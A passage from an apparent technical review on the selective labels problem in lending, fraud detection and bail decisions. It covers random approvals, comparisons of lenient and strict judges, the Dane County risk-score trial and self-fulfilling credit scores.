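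The researchers tried starting cut-offs from 500 to 800, simulated 10,000 scores for each, and tested the resulting rules on a million simulated applicants. Low starting cut-offs could lead to nearly the best possible decisions, but starting at 650 or above made the later decisions essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. A bank whose borrowers have almost all repaid has little evidence about the score at which the repayment rate falls to 70%.

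Retraining doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender that starts out too strict stays too strict if its new models never accept anyone the old model would have rejected. Some learning methods behave this way because they change a model only when it makes errors on its training data, where the rejection of a good applicant never appears as an error. The proof doesn't cover every lender, since a model that extrapolates to applicants below the cut-off may lower it, rightly or wrongly.

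The researchers propose an *exploring policy*, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. They prove that a lender can use the resulting outcomes, weighted as above, to find the best policy. One of their exploring policies accepts applicants whom the model expects to repay and uses chance only for the rest. They also mention a fixed schedule, such as accepting every *n*th case, although staff who knew the schedule could reorder applications to suit themselves.

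Very small chances of approval make the estimates unstable, as Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge. If the lender in the running example approved at random only 1 in 100 of the 400 applicants it would otherwise reject, it would make four loans to them. Each default among those loans would count as 100, so one default more or fewer would move the estimated overall bad rate by 10 percentage points.

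### A simulation of repeated retraining

Lenders retrain their scorecards regularly, so each scorecard helps select the data for the next. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, simulated this cycle to find out whether the usual performance measures would reveal a problem. Scarone describes the experiment more fully in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (2026), a summary of his doctoral research. It works as follows:

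1. The bank begins with a random sample of people whose outcomes it knows, and trains a model on them.
2. A random group of new applicants arrives. The bank lends to those the model expects to repay and sees only their outcomes.
3. The bank adds the new data, retrains the model and repeats the process for ten rounds.

The researchers used three data sets: credit card customers in Taiwan (the Default data set), loans from the Chinese peer-to-peer platform PPDai, and Lending Club loans. They ran each with random forests and gradient boosting, two kinds of model built from decision trees. An earlier paper, Scarone and Baeza-Yates's *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025), used a version of the cycle in which the bank started with 6,000 or 10,000 of Default's 30,000 customers, depending on the model.

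The 2026 study compared seven ways of treating rejected applicants. One ignored them. Another, the "oracle", used their true outcomes, which a real bank wouldn't have. The other five were corrections described earlier: parcelling, fuzzy augmentation, extrapolation, shallow self-learning and Twins.

The researchers measured the share of defaulters in the training data to track how far it drifted from the population. In the Default dataset, 22.0% of all customers defaulted. After ten rounds with gradient boosting, the share in the training data was 17.1% when the bank ignored rejected applicants and 26.8% when it used extrapolation. Ignoring rejected applicants left too few defaulters in the data, while extrapolation added too many because it labeled those applicants with the same model that had rejected them. Fuzzy augmentation and Twins stayed about as close to 22% as the oracle did. This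 counts in their favor, but a method can match the overall share and still mislabel individual applicants.

The usual measures, accuracy and recall, were misleading. Extrapolation scored highest of the seven methods on both in all six combinations of data set and model, although it used no real outcomes from rejected applicants. The oracle was less accurate than the model that ignored rejected applicants. Scarone explains that real outcomes are more varied than filtered ones, which makes them harder to learn.

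Filtering can also raise accuracy without making a model better at predicting, as with the strictest lender in the Edinburgh studies. A model that predicted repayment for everyone would be right 78% of the time on data with a 22.0% default rate, and 83% of the time on data with a 17.1% rate.

The researchers therefore also measured *rejection quality*, the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted minus the share who would have repaid. If 60 of 100 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. They call this measure kickout, but it differs from Ribeiro and Raimundo's kickout, which compares the borrowers two models would approve.

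In the last part of the study, the bank approved a fraction of the applicants its model rejected and learned their outcomes. On the Default dataset with gradient boosting, approving all rejected applicants instead of none lowered accuracy by 1.5% and raised rejection quality by 16%. Anyone judging by accuracy would have approved none of them. Approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at what the study calls near-zero cost.

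Accounts of this research differ on what happens to recall. The study's abstract reports the collapse that Bücker cites, but Scarone's summary lists recall among the measures that made extrapolation look best. In the 2025 paper, accuracy fell slightly over time while precision and recall rose. A lender therefore shouldn't rely on any one of these measures for warning.

The finding about 2% to 5% is also easy to apply too broadly. A simulated bank can compare its training data with the true default rate because the data set contains everyone's outcome. A real bank has to estimate that rate from its random approvals, and 5% of 400 rejected applicants is only 20 loans, the same number that produced the wide interval above. The "near-zero" cost is probably optimistic too, because the people in these data sets had all received credit from a real lender, and the people lenders reject may be much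 worse risks. At Monedo, 66% of the loans approved at random went bad.

### How long to keep taking a chance

Every random approval involves a choice between making the best decision now and learning something that improves later ones. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes this choice as unavoidable for lenders. The title refers to slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing.

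Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best policy for a simple case, in which all applicants look alike and repay with the same unknown probability. The lender keeps two numbers: *n*, the number of loans it has seen (including imaginary ones that represent its initial beliefs), and *p*, the share repaid. It breaks even if a share *c* of borrowers repay. The value of being in this position is

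*V*(*n*, *p*) = max{0, *p* − *c* + *γ*[*p* · *V*(*n* + 1, *p*₊) + (1 − *p*) · *V*(*n* + 1, *p*₋)]}

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the new estimates after a repayment and after a default, and *γ*, slightly below 1, discounts later profits. The zero is the value of refusing to lend. *p* − *c* is the expected profit on the next loan, and the bracketed part is the value of what the lender can do after seeing the result. The lender should make the loan if the total is above zero, even if *p* is below *c*.

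For example, suppose a repaid loan earns $20 and a default costs $80, so the lender breaks even when 80% repay. It has made four loans to a new kind of applicant, and three were repaid, so it estimates a 75% chance of repayment and expects to lose $5 on the next loan. It could make two more loans and carry on only if both borrowers repay. It estimates a 60% chance that both will, and its estimate of the repayment rate would then rise to 83%. Each further loan would earn $3.33 on average. With *γ* at 0.99, an endless series of such loans is worth about $333, so the plan as a whole is worth about $190.

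If the 75% came from 1,000 loans instead of four, two more repayments would hardly change it, and the lender should stop. Wei proves the general result that the best policy is lenient at first and raises the repayment rate it requires toward the break-even point as outcomes accumulate.

The policy maximizes profit, but it can make a mistake permanent. Once the lender stops approving these applicants, it sees no more outcomes and has no reason to start again. Suppose 90% of them would repay. A lender that gave up if either of the next two borrowers defaulted would wrongly abandon the group 19% of the time. The optimal policy may tolerate more defaults, but it can also stop after a run of bad luck.

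Wei proves that a lender should always accept some applicants, whatever it has seen so far, if it instead cares about its average profit over an unlimited future, with later profits counting as much as present ones. So a lender that discounts future profits may want a trial period, but one that wants to keep checking its model needs a permanent program of random approvals.

*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the theory to applicants who differ. If applicants fall into a limited number of types, the lender runs a separate version of the policy for each. Otherwise, the lender gets the estimates from a classifier. Both approaches assume that the lender can learn from one decision before making many others. That is a strong assumption in lending, because outcomes take up to two years and the economy may change meanwhile.

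Deliberate experiments aren't always necessary. In simulations from *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022), lenders that explored did better than a "greedy" lender, which always acted on its current estimates, when the pool of applicants was fixed. When new applicants kept arriving, the greedy lender could do better than those that explored, because the newcomers were varied enough for it to learn what it needed. That variety helps only if some of the newcomers qualify under the lender's current rule.

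The cost of exploring also depends on what the random decision is. Lending to someone who defaults can cost much more than handling an existing debt less effectively. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, a collector that made 8% of its decisions at random for nine months scored about 0.5% lower than one that made none at random. The difference was $1.66 per decision in one version of the simulation and $1.41 in the other, though the researchers did not evaluate the full effect on cash collected.

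### Fraud screening and tax audits

Payment companies face the lender's problem on a shorter timescale. If a company blocks a payment as fraudulent, no cardholder disputes it, so the company can't tell whether the payment was genuine. Michael Manapat of Stripe explained in a talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, that adding randomness to a live system lets a company evaluate its current model correctly and collect unbiased data to train the next one.

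Suppose a company flags 10,000 payments, lets 500 of them through at random, and finds that 300 of those 500 are fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so about 6,000 of the flagged payments were fraudulent and 4,000 were genuine. If another 2,000 fraudulent payments were never flagged, the model caught about 6,000 of 8,000, or 75%. The company can then train a new model on the 500 released payments, each with a weight of 20, and all the unflagged payments.

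According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, and the company's Radar system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. A million payments would include roughly 1,000 frauds and 1,000 genuine payments that Radar blocks by mistake. If Radar stopped 800 of the frauds, more than half of the payments it blocked would be genuine. Stripe could measure that share well by letting through a few hundred blocked payments at random, whereas measuring the fraud rate across all payments would take a random sample of tens of thousands. Random approval is therefore most efficient among cases the model has already flagged as suspicious.

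A company can also use a proxy instead of letting payments through. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which describes a fraud detection system built on a language model, tested a proxy by replaying past payments. The system released the same group of payments with the proxy as with the true outcomes, although the proxy chose a slightly broader band. Compared with a fixed model, the share of fraud caught rose by 12.3 percentage points with the proxy and 15.0 with the true outcomes. The paper cautions that the proxy doesn't show whether any particular blocked payment was fraudulent. The test also needed true outcomes, which a company can't observe for payments it actually blocks.

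Tax authorities are in the reverse position to lenders, since they usually discover errors only in the returns they audit, not in those they accept. The US Internal Revenue Service's National Research Program audits a random sample of returns, which helps the agency estimate how much tax goes unpaid and choose returns for its ordinary audits. A random audit takes up a taxpayer's time even if they made no mistakes, whereas a random approval gives an applicant a loan they wanted. Audit results are also less certain than loan repayments, because an auditor can miss hidden income.

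### Objections to lending by lot

Lenders object first to the losses. They can reduce these by sampling only from applicants just below the cut-off, who are probably the least risky of those rejected. In the running example, the lender might sample only from the 250 people with a predicted risk of 10%. If it approved 25 of them at random and 3 defaulted, it would estimate 30 defaults among the 250, which would help it decide whether to lower the cut-off. It would still have no outcomes for the other 150 rejected applicants, so even ignoring sampling error, the overall bad rate could be anywhere from 6% to 21%.

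The lender could also limit its losses by capping the size of randomly approved loans. A cap of $200 on loans that are normally $1,000 would cut the largest possible loss by 80%. But people may find a $200 loan easier to repay, so its default rate may understate the rate on $1,000 loans. The lender could test for this by giving $200 loans to some of the applicants it would normally accept, but any difference it found among these lower-risk applicants might not hold for higher-risk ones.

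The harm to borrowers is a more serious objection. Someone who can't repay may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record, and the lender knowingly made the loan against its own model's recommendation. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that complete randomization can be unethical, and give the example of releasing defendants by a coin flip. An AI company likewise couldn't choose at random which dangerous requests to answer, because one mistake might kill people.

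The harm from a small loan is usually more limited, and rejection does harm too. If 20% of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the other 320 missed out on loans they would have repaid. Scarone and Baeza-Yates include both errors in a "social cost", which adds the number of good applicants refused and the number of bad ones accepted, each multiplied by a chosen weight. They describe the good applicants as harmed and the bad ones as benefited, because the bad ones got loans they couldn't repay. But defaulting may harm those borrowers, so the weights need to reflect what default does to the borrower as well as to the lender.

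When approving loans at random, a lender can leave out applicants who plainly couldn't afford the payments, and responsible lending laws may require it to. The results then apply only to the applicants who remain. The lender could also protect borrowers by promising not to pursue or report defaults on the random loans. But borrowers who knew about the promise would have less reason to repay, so the lender would no longer be measuring how people repay ordinary loans.

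Finally, a lottery treats people with identical applications differently. An ordinary cut-off already separates an applicant who scores 599 from one who scores 600, but at least their scores differ. Loan officers also treat applicants unequally when they make exceptions, often without recording why. If the lender still accepts everyone above the cut-off and uses the lottery only to approve some applicants below it, nobody loses a loan because of the draw. Randomly rejecting applicants above the cut-off would be harder to justify, and the lender would learn less from it because it already sees how such applicants repay.

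If every rejected applicant has the same odds of approval, the lender may still learn too little about small groups. In the earlier example, where the lender had turned down 180 of a district's 200 applicants, approving 5% of those 180 would produce nine loans. Raising the odds there to 20% would produce 36, and the weights would keep the district from counting too heavily in the overall estimate. But residents of other districts would have a smaller chance of a loan because of where they live, and if the districts differ in racial makeup, the lender might have to defend those odds under discrimination law.

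## Comparing lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. Two similar defendants can therefore get different decisions because of who was on duty that day. Courts can't release defendants at random, but researchers can learn from these differences much as a lender would learn from random approvals.

Soon after an arrest and long before any trial, a judge either releases the defendant or detains them, sometimes by setting bail the defendant can't pay. A released defendant may fail to appear in court or commit a new crime, and either counts as a failure. Nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have failed. More than 60% of Americans live in places that use risk scores to inform such decisions, according to Liu and colleagues, so it matters whether the scores do better than the judges.

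### What judges know that models don't

Suppose 100 young men have identical criminal records. A judge releases the 60 who came to court with their families, and 6 of them (10%) fail. The judge detains the other 40, of whom 20 would have failed. The court's data don't record whether families attended, so a model trained on the released men estimates everyone's risk at 10% and recommends releasing all 100. An analyst who trusts the model would expect 10 failures, but there would be 26. The judge would look needlessly strict to the analyst, even though seeing who came with family helped the judge predict who would fail.

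As with the loan officer's overrides, the records would look the same if the model had been right and the judge had relied on something irrelevant, such as the men's clothes.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. When a model was stricter than the loan officers and rejected someone they had accepted, the repayment records showed which was right. When it was more lenient and accepted someone they had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment record. A fair test can therefore use only the first kind of disagreement.

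### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a test of this kind, called *contraction* because it shrinks the group of people a lenient judge released:

1. Train a model on released defendants from other cases.
2. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants.
3. Use the model to rank the people this judge released from riskiest to safest.
4. Remove the riskiest, as if the model had detained them, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's.
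5. Count the failures among those who remain, divide by all the defendants the lenient judge saw, and compare the result with the stricter judge's record.

For example, suppose the most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of them fail. The model would detain the 200 riskiest of the 900, including 50 of the 90 who fail. That leaves 700 people released and 40 failures. If a strict judge also releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 56 fail, the model would have led to 16 fewer failures than the strict judge while detaining the same number of people.

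This calculation uses only observed outcomes, so it doesn't matter what the lenient judge knew about the people released. It also reflects the strict judge's private information, because that information affects the 56 failures. The method doesn't require outcomes to be missing at random.

The comparison requires the two judges to see similar defendants. If the lenient judge works on weekday mornings and the strict one on Saturday nights, their cases may differ, and researchers would have to compare judges within the same court and shift. Both judges must also release defendants under the same conditions. A strict judge who orders electronic monitoring for everyone released may have fewer failures because of the monitoring.

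One pair of judges rarely has enough cases for a reliable comparison. With 1,000 cases each, the 95% interval for the difference of 16 failures runs from 3 in the strict judge's favor to 35 in the model's. With 10,000 each, it would run from about 10 to 22 per 1,000 in the model's favor. Researchers therefore usually pool judges who are about equally lenient.

Contraction tests a combined policy, in which the lenient judge decides first and the model then detains more people. The result of 40 failures therefore assumes that the model would also detain the 100 people the lenient judge detained. Suppose instead that the model's own list of the 300 riskiest defendants includes only 40 of those 100. It would release the other 60, whose outcomes are unknown, and detain 260 people whom the judge released. If 35 of the other 640 people the judge released failed, the model's total could be anywhere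 from 35 to 95 failures, a range that includes the strict judge's 56.

Contraction also cannot test a policy that releases more than 90% of defendants, or assess the risk of releasing people whom no judge releases. A very lenient judge is therefore valuable. If the most lenient judge released only 72% of defendants, researchers could test only policies that release 72% or fewer.

A bank could use contraction if it assigned applications to loan officers at random and some officers were much more lenient than others. A lender with a single automated scorecard effectively has only one judge.

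### The New York City study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied more than half a million New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on defendants' charges, criminal records and ages. The model predicted failure to appear in court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law. The paper often calls this risk "crime" for short.

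The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. This is good evidence that the judges made mistakes, because it uses only observed outcomes. They may still have been right to detain the rest of that group.

The researchers then used contraction, starting from the most lenient fifth of judges. For the same number of extra detentions, following the model's risk ranking would have prevented more failures than the stricter judges did. The stricter judges detained some low-risk defendants and still released some high-risk ones.

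The study's best-known estimates come from a simulation in which the model replaced the judges. It reduced crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, or the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These estimates require more assumptions than contraction does, because the model would release some people whom judges had detained. The researchers estimated those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar recorded details, and checked how the results would change if the detained were riskier than those similar defendants. The jailing estimate is probably less secure, because a large cut in jailing means releasing many people whose outcomes nobody saw.

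Judges may also care about outcomes the model wasn't predicting. A judge may detain someone who is likely to appear in court because the judge is worried about violence. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore looked at other outcomes, and found simulated reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. They also found that these gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities.

A simulation can't show what happens when judges see a model's advice and are free to ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most chose overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so some judges do have useful private information, which a comparison with the average judge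 would miss.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Judges' records can also provide an estimate of how many people detained by even the most lenient judge would have failed if released. Suppose a third judge, between the strict and lenient ones, releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 72 of those released fail.

| Judge | Released per 1,000 | Failures per 1,000 | Failure rate among released |
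|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 56 | 8% |
| Middle | 800 | 72 | 9% |
| Lenient | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Imaginary judge who releases everyone | 1,000 | 110 (estimate) | 11% (estimate) |

The failure rate rises by one percentage point for every 100 more people released. If the pattern continues, a judge who released everyone would see 110 failures, including 20 among the last 100 defendants. Without that assumption, the lenient judge's record implies only that the total would be between 90 and 190.

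It's impossible to confirm from the three judges' records that the pattern continues. If the last 100 defendants include most of the people accused of serious violence, half of those 100 might fail, bringing the total to 140. The pattern could also be misleading if lenient judges were better than strict ones at spotting risky defendants. Extrapolation is most believable over a short distance, as here.

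*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the assignment of judges as an *instrumental variable*. The judge affects whether a defendant goes free, but because judges are assigned randomly, the assignment is unrelated to how risky the defendant was. The bivariate probit model needs this kind of variable, and lenders rarely have one.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) cites Arnold, Dobbie and Hull among several teams that have used judges' differing release rates in this way. The three economists used New York City cases to study racial discrimination by algorithms. They define an algorithm as discriminatory if it recommends release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who pose the same risk. Measuring this requires an estimate of how many people in each group would fail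 if released. If the estimate for one group is 110 in 1,000, researchers can estimate what share of the 890 who would not fail the algorithm would detain, then repeat the calculation for the other group. An error in the extrapolation for either group would carry over into the estimate of discrimination.

### When biased decisions favor the people they harmed

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that selective labels can lead a model trained on a prejudiced judge's decisions to favor the group the judge was prejudiced against.

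Their main example is police searches, where officers learn whether someone is carrying contraband only by searching them. Suppose half of the pedestrians in each of two groups behave nervously, and 40% of the nervous ones carry contraband, compared with 10% of the others, so the overall rate is 25% in both groups. Officers search only the nervous people in the first group and find contraband on 40% of them. Because of prejudice, they search everyone in the second group and find it on 25%. If the data record a person's group but not their behavior, a model trained on the searches will rate the second group as less risky.

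Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*, and prove that it also happens when prejudice leads to fewer known outcomes. In lending, an officer might demand stronger private evidence of reliability from one district's applicants than from everyone else. The few who got loans would be unusually good risks, so a model trained on their repayment records would favor the district. The model would also become less accurate about the district, because it would overestimate how likely the other applicants there were to repay.

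The result depends on how the analyst handles the missing outcomes. A model trained to predict the officers' decisions reproduces their prejudice. So does a model trained on the assumption that the people officers didn't search were carrying nothing. In lending, counting every rejected applicant as a default has a similar effect.

Rambachan and Roth used records of more than 350,000 New York police searches from 2008 to 2013. To simulate officers with different levels of prejudice, they varied which half of the search results they hid. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as private information and withheld them from the final models. As the simulated officers became more prejudiced against African Americans, a model trained on search results put fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models that predicted the decision to search, or that counted people not searched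 as carrying nothing, put more African Americans in that half.

These simulations show that the effect can occur, but not how common it is. The theory assumes that officers have useful private information and honestly record what they find. It also assumes that the model has data on each person's race or can infer it from other details. If it can't, the effect may go in either direction. This limitation is important for lenders in countries that forbid them to use race in their scorecards.

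### Cases on which all the experts agree

Comparing judges works only if they disagree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that judges may all agree on the clearest cases. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A model trained on released defendants would learn nothing about people held for murder and might rate some of them as low risks.

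The researchers suggest treating agreement among experts as evidence that they are right. They train a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. If the predicted chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome is below 5%, they assume the experts were right and use the experts' decision as the label. They can then reweight the remaining cases with known outcomes. This is a limited version of counting every rejected applicant as a default, because it applies only to people whom almost nobody would accept.

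They tested the idea on calls about 47,305 children to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. Adding the experts' labels did not change the model's measured accuracy, probably because there were few calls that staff were almost certain to dismiss.

The researchers then altered the data so that staff dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated calls now did badly on the dismissed ones, and a test on investigated calls alone didn't reveal the problem. A model can fail this way when its training data leaves out the easy cases. Because the researchers made the staff right by design, the result isn't evidence that real experts' dismissals can be trusted.

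If experts agree because they share a prejudice, the method would teach that prejudice to the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues left this problem to later work. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) used simulations to vary how far experts shared a bias affecting women. Combining experts' decisions with known outcomes gave the best results in every case except the one where shared bias made the method fail. But someone with real data may not be able to tell whether their experts share a bias, because shared knowledge and shared prejudice both produce agreement.

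Researchers can also ask experts to guess the missing outcomes and keep the guesses separate from the facts. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. The study uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcomes are certain and compares the model with experts' guesses for the rest. Readers can then see which results depend on expert opinion.

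### The Dane County trial

Courts can also learn about a risk score by randomizing who sees it. In 2017, New Jersey began replacing much of its judges' discretion with algorithmic risk assessments, and the number of people in jail awaiting trial later fell by 67%. But as Liu and colleagues note, the effects of such scores are hard to separate from those of wider reforms. A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by giving the judge a score in some cases and withholding it in others. The judge made the final decision in every case.

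The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula based on a defendant's age and criminal history. It rates the risks of failing to appear in court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula uses these ratings to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. Imai and co-authors published the first analysis of the trial in 2023. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) later used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone.

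They count two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who wouldn't have committed one if released on a signature bond. Nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions directly, but the trial shows whether judges make more or fewer of them when they see the score.

Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge gives 750 of them signature bonds, and 190 of those released commit new crimes while 560 do not. With the score, the judge gives 760 signature bonds, and 185 commit new crimes while 575 do not. Because defendants are assigned at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who wouldn't offend if released. The judge with the score releases 15 more of these people, and so imposes unnecessary bail on about 15 fewer. That judge also makes 5 fewer mistaken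 releases, so the score prevents about 20 mistakes in all. The total number of mistakes in each half remains unknown.

D'Amour shows that this calculation needs only the two quantities used in contraction, the number released and the number of failures. If an unnecessary detention does ℓ times as much harm as a failure, then

change in harm = (1 + ℓ) × change in failures − ℓ × change in releases

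The formula also applies to two judges who receive cases at random. The strict judge in the earlier example released 200 fewer people per 1,000 than the lenient judge and had 34 fewer failures, so 166 of the extra detentions were unnecessary. The strict judge did less harm only if a failure is at least 4.9 times as bad as an unnecessary detention.

The trial depends on defendants not knowing whether the judge saw the score, because knowing could change how they behave. Seeing the score in one case also must not influence the judge's decision in the next. The researchers used only first arrests to make this second condition more plausible.

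### Results for the judge and the score

Seeing the score made little difference to the judge's decisions. The judge disagreed with the score's recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing the score and in 24% after seeing it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake, and the judge wasn't reliably right when overruling the score.

The trial never let the score decide by itself, so the researchers could only calculate bounds for how it would have done. According to the counts in their 2024 draft, the score and the judge disagreed in two ways when the judge couldn't see it:

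| Score's recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases out of 943 | Outcome on a signature bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | Known |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | Unknown |

The known outcomes can be enough to settle the comparison. If 65 of the 195 people committed new crimes, following the score would have meant unnecessary bail for the other 130. Even if the judge's bail was unnecessary for all 89 people in the second row, the score would have led to 41 more such mistakes than the judge made.

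Using both halves of the trial narrows the bounds. For the total error rate, the half without the score gives bounds about 19 percentage points apart, because mistakes in either direction are possible for those 89 people. When the judge saw the score, there were only 70 such cases out of 948, so the bounds are at most about 15 points apart. D'Amour explains that choosing the more informative half separately for people who failed and people who didn't can narrow them further. This improves on contraction, which relies on the single most lenient decision-maker.

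Using the score alone would have led to clearly more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed, while the difference in mistaken releases was generally not significant. For new crimes, the data favor the judge over the score if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the data for defendants as a whole don't show which did better. The data didn't favor the score at any of the relative weights the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

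This is consistent with the New York City study. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their model with judges at the same release rate, but the Dane County score recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge deciding without it imposed cash bail on 25%. Some of the extra unnecessary bail may therefore come from a badly placed cut-off rather than poor ranking, as some errors did in the Edinburgh studies.

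Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3. They gave it the same information the score uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release for each defendant. It would have imposed far more unnecessary bail than the judge in every group they examined, and the difference in mistaken releases was again generally not significant. Llama 3 is much weaker than current models, so we can infer little from this result about how they would do. Researchers could run a newer model on the same cases without a new trial, although the bounds would be wide if it often recommended release where the judge had imposed bail.

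The trial's results come from one county and about 40% of the planned cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. Cash bail doesn't always mean jail, because some defendants pay it, and some people with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority has asked for them to be held. The analysis also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if they would also have committed one after paying bail.

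## Predictions that hide or change their own outcomes in credit and medicine

Using a prediction can change a person's outcome, which the methods described so far treat as fixed. Under those methods, a rejected applicant either would or would not have repaid, and the lender tries to find out which. But a lender that expects someone to default may charge them a higher interest rate, and the higher payments may cause the default. The lender's records then show what happened, but not what would have happened with a better score.

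### Credit scores that cause defaults

This effect is hard to measure because people with low scores also default more often for other reasons. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) uses a scoring rule that changes people's scores without changing their credit reports. When someone applies for a loan, the lender's check appears on their report as an inquiry, and extra inquiries can lower their score. The rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one.

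Suppose two people each apply to two lenders. One makes the second application after 13 days and the other after 15. Their credit reports look almost the same, but the first person has one counted inquiry and the second has two. Economists call comparing people just on either side of a cut-off a *regression discontinuity*. It assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, which might not be true if better-organized borrowers knew about the rule and applied in time.

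An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. The default rate didn't change among people with clean records, but it rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people who already had serious problems on their credit reports. This may be because five points matter most when lenders are already unsure about a borrower. For people with serious problems on their reports, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. If low scorers in this group defaulted 20 percentage points more often than high scorers, the scores themselves would cause at least 2.6 of those points.

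Purnanandam and Wirth studied the same question in an online lending marketplace, using a regulatory change from March 2020 that changed people's ratings. According to Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*, they too found an effect on default when the underlying record stayed the same, so the effect is probably not specific to the 14-day rule.

A company that produces credit scores may have no reason to prevent these defaults. Duarte and Fonseca show that this depends on whether it aims for accurate forecasts or for a clear separation between defaulters and everyone else. Suppose 100 borrowers have high scores and 100 have low ones. If scores had no effect, 5 high scorers and 20 low scorers would default. But lenders charge low scorers more, so 30 of them default.

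| | Scores have no effect | Scores cause 10 defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among 100 high scorers | 5 | 5 |
| Defaults among 100 low scorers | 20 | 30 |
| Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Squared error of a correct forecast (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.129 |

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a score separates defaulters from borrowers who repay, and it improves because a larger share of the defaulters now have low scores. The squared error gets worse even if the company correctly forecasts the 5% and 30% risks, because it's harder to predict who will default in a group with a 30% risk than in one with a 20% risk. A lender that chooses the score with the highest AUC may therefore choose one that causes more defaults. The lender loses money on those defaults, so judging scores by profit would give it a reason to avoid them.

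Random approval doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the lender charges randomly approved applicants the interest rate that goes with their score, it learns how often they default at that rate. To find out how much the score contributes to those defaults, the lender would also have to vary the rate or the score.

### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative when its use changes the outcome or the population it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the phenomenon this name in machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. Lending can involve both kinds of change, and it also involves missing outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes feedback from a lender's approvals, which determine which loans enter its training data, from feedback from its interest rates, which can make borrowers default. People may also respond to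 predictions deliberately. The paper's example is a hospital patient who exaggerates symptoms because the hospital gives high-risk patients extra follow-up care.

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error on existing data. If predictions are performative, the error that matters is the one on the data that result from using the model. Let R(*φ*, *θ*) be the average error of model *θ* on data from a period when model *φ* was in use. The *performative risk* of a new model *θ* is R(*θ*, *θ*), which is also

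R(*φ*, *θ*) + [R(*θ*, *θ*) − R(*φ*, *θ*)]

*Performative Power* (2022) uses such a decomposition to distinguish *learning* from *steering*. A company learns when it reduces the first term by fitting existing data better, and steers when it reduces the second term by changing people's behavior or circumstances so that they become easier to predict. The defaults in the table improve the score's AUC through steering.

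Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, connect steering to the power of digital platforms over their users. The same reasoning applies to credit. An applicant misjudged by one small lender can go elsewhere, but an applicant with a low score that most lenders use has few alternatives.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

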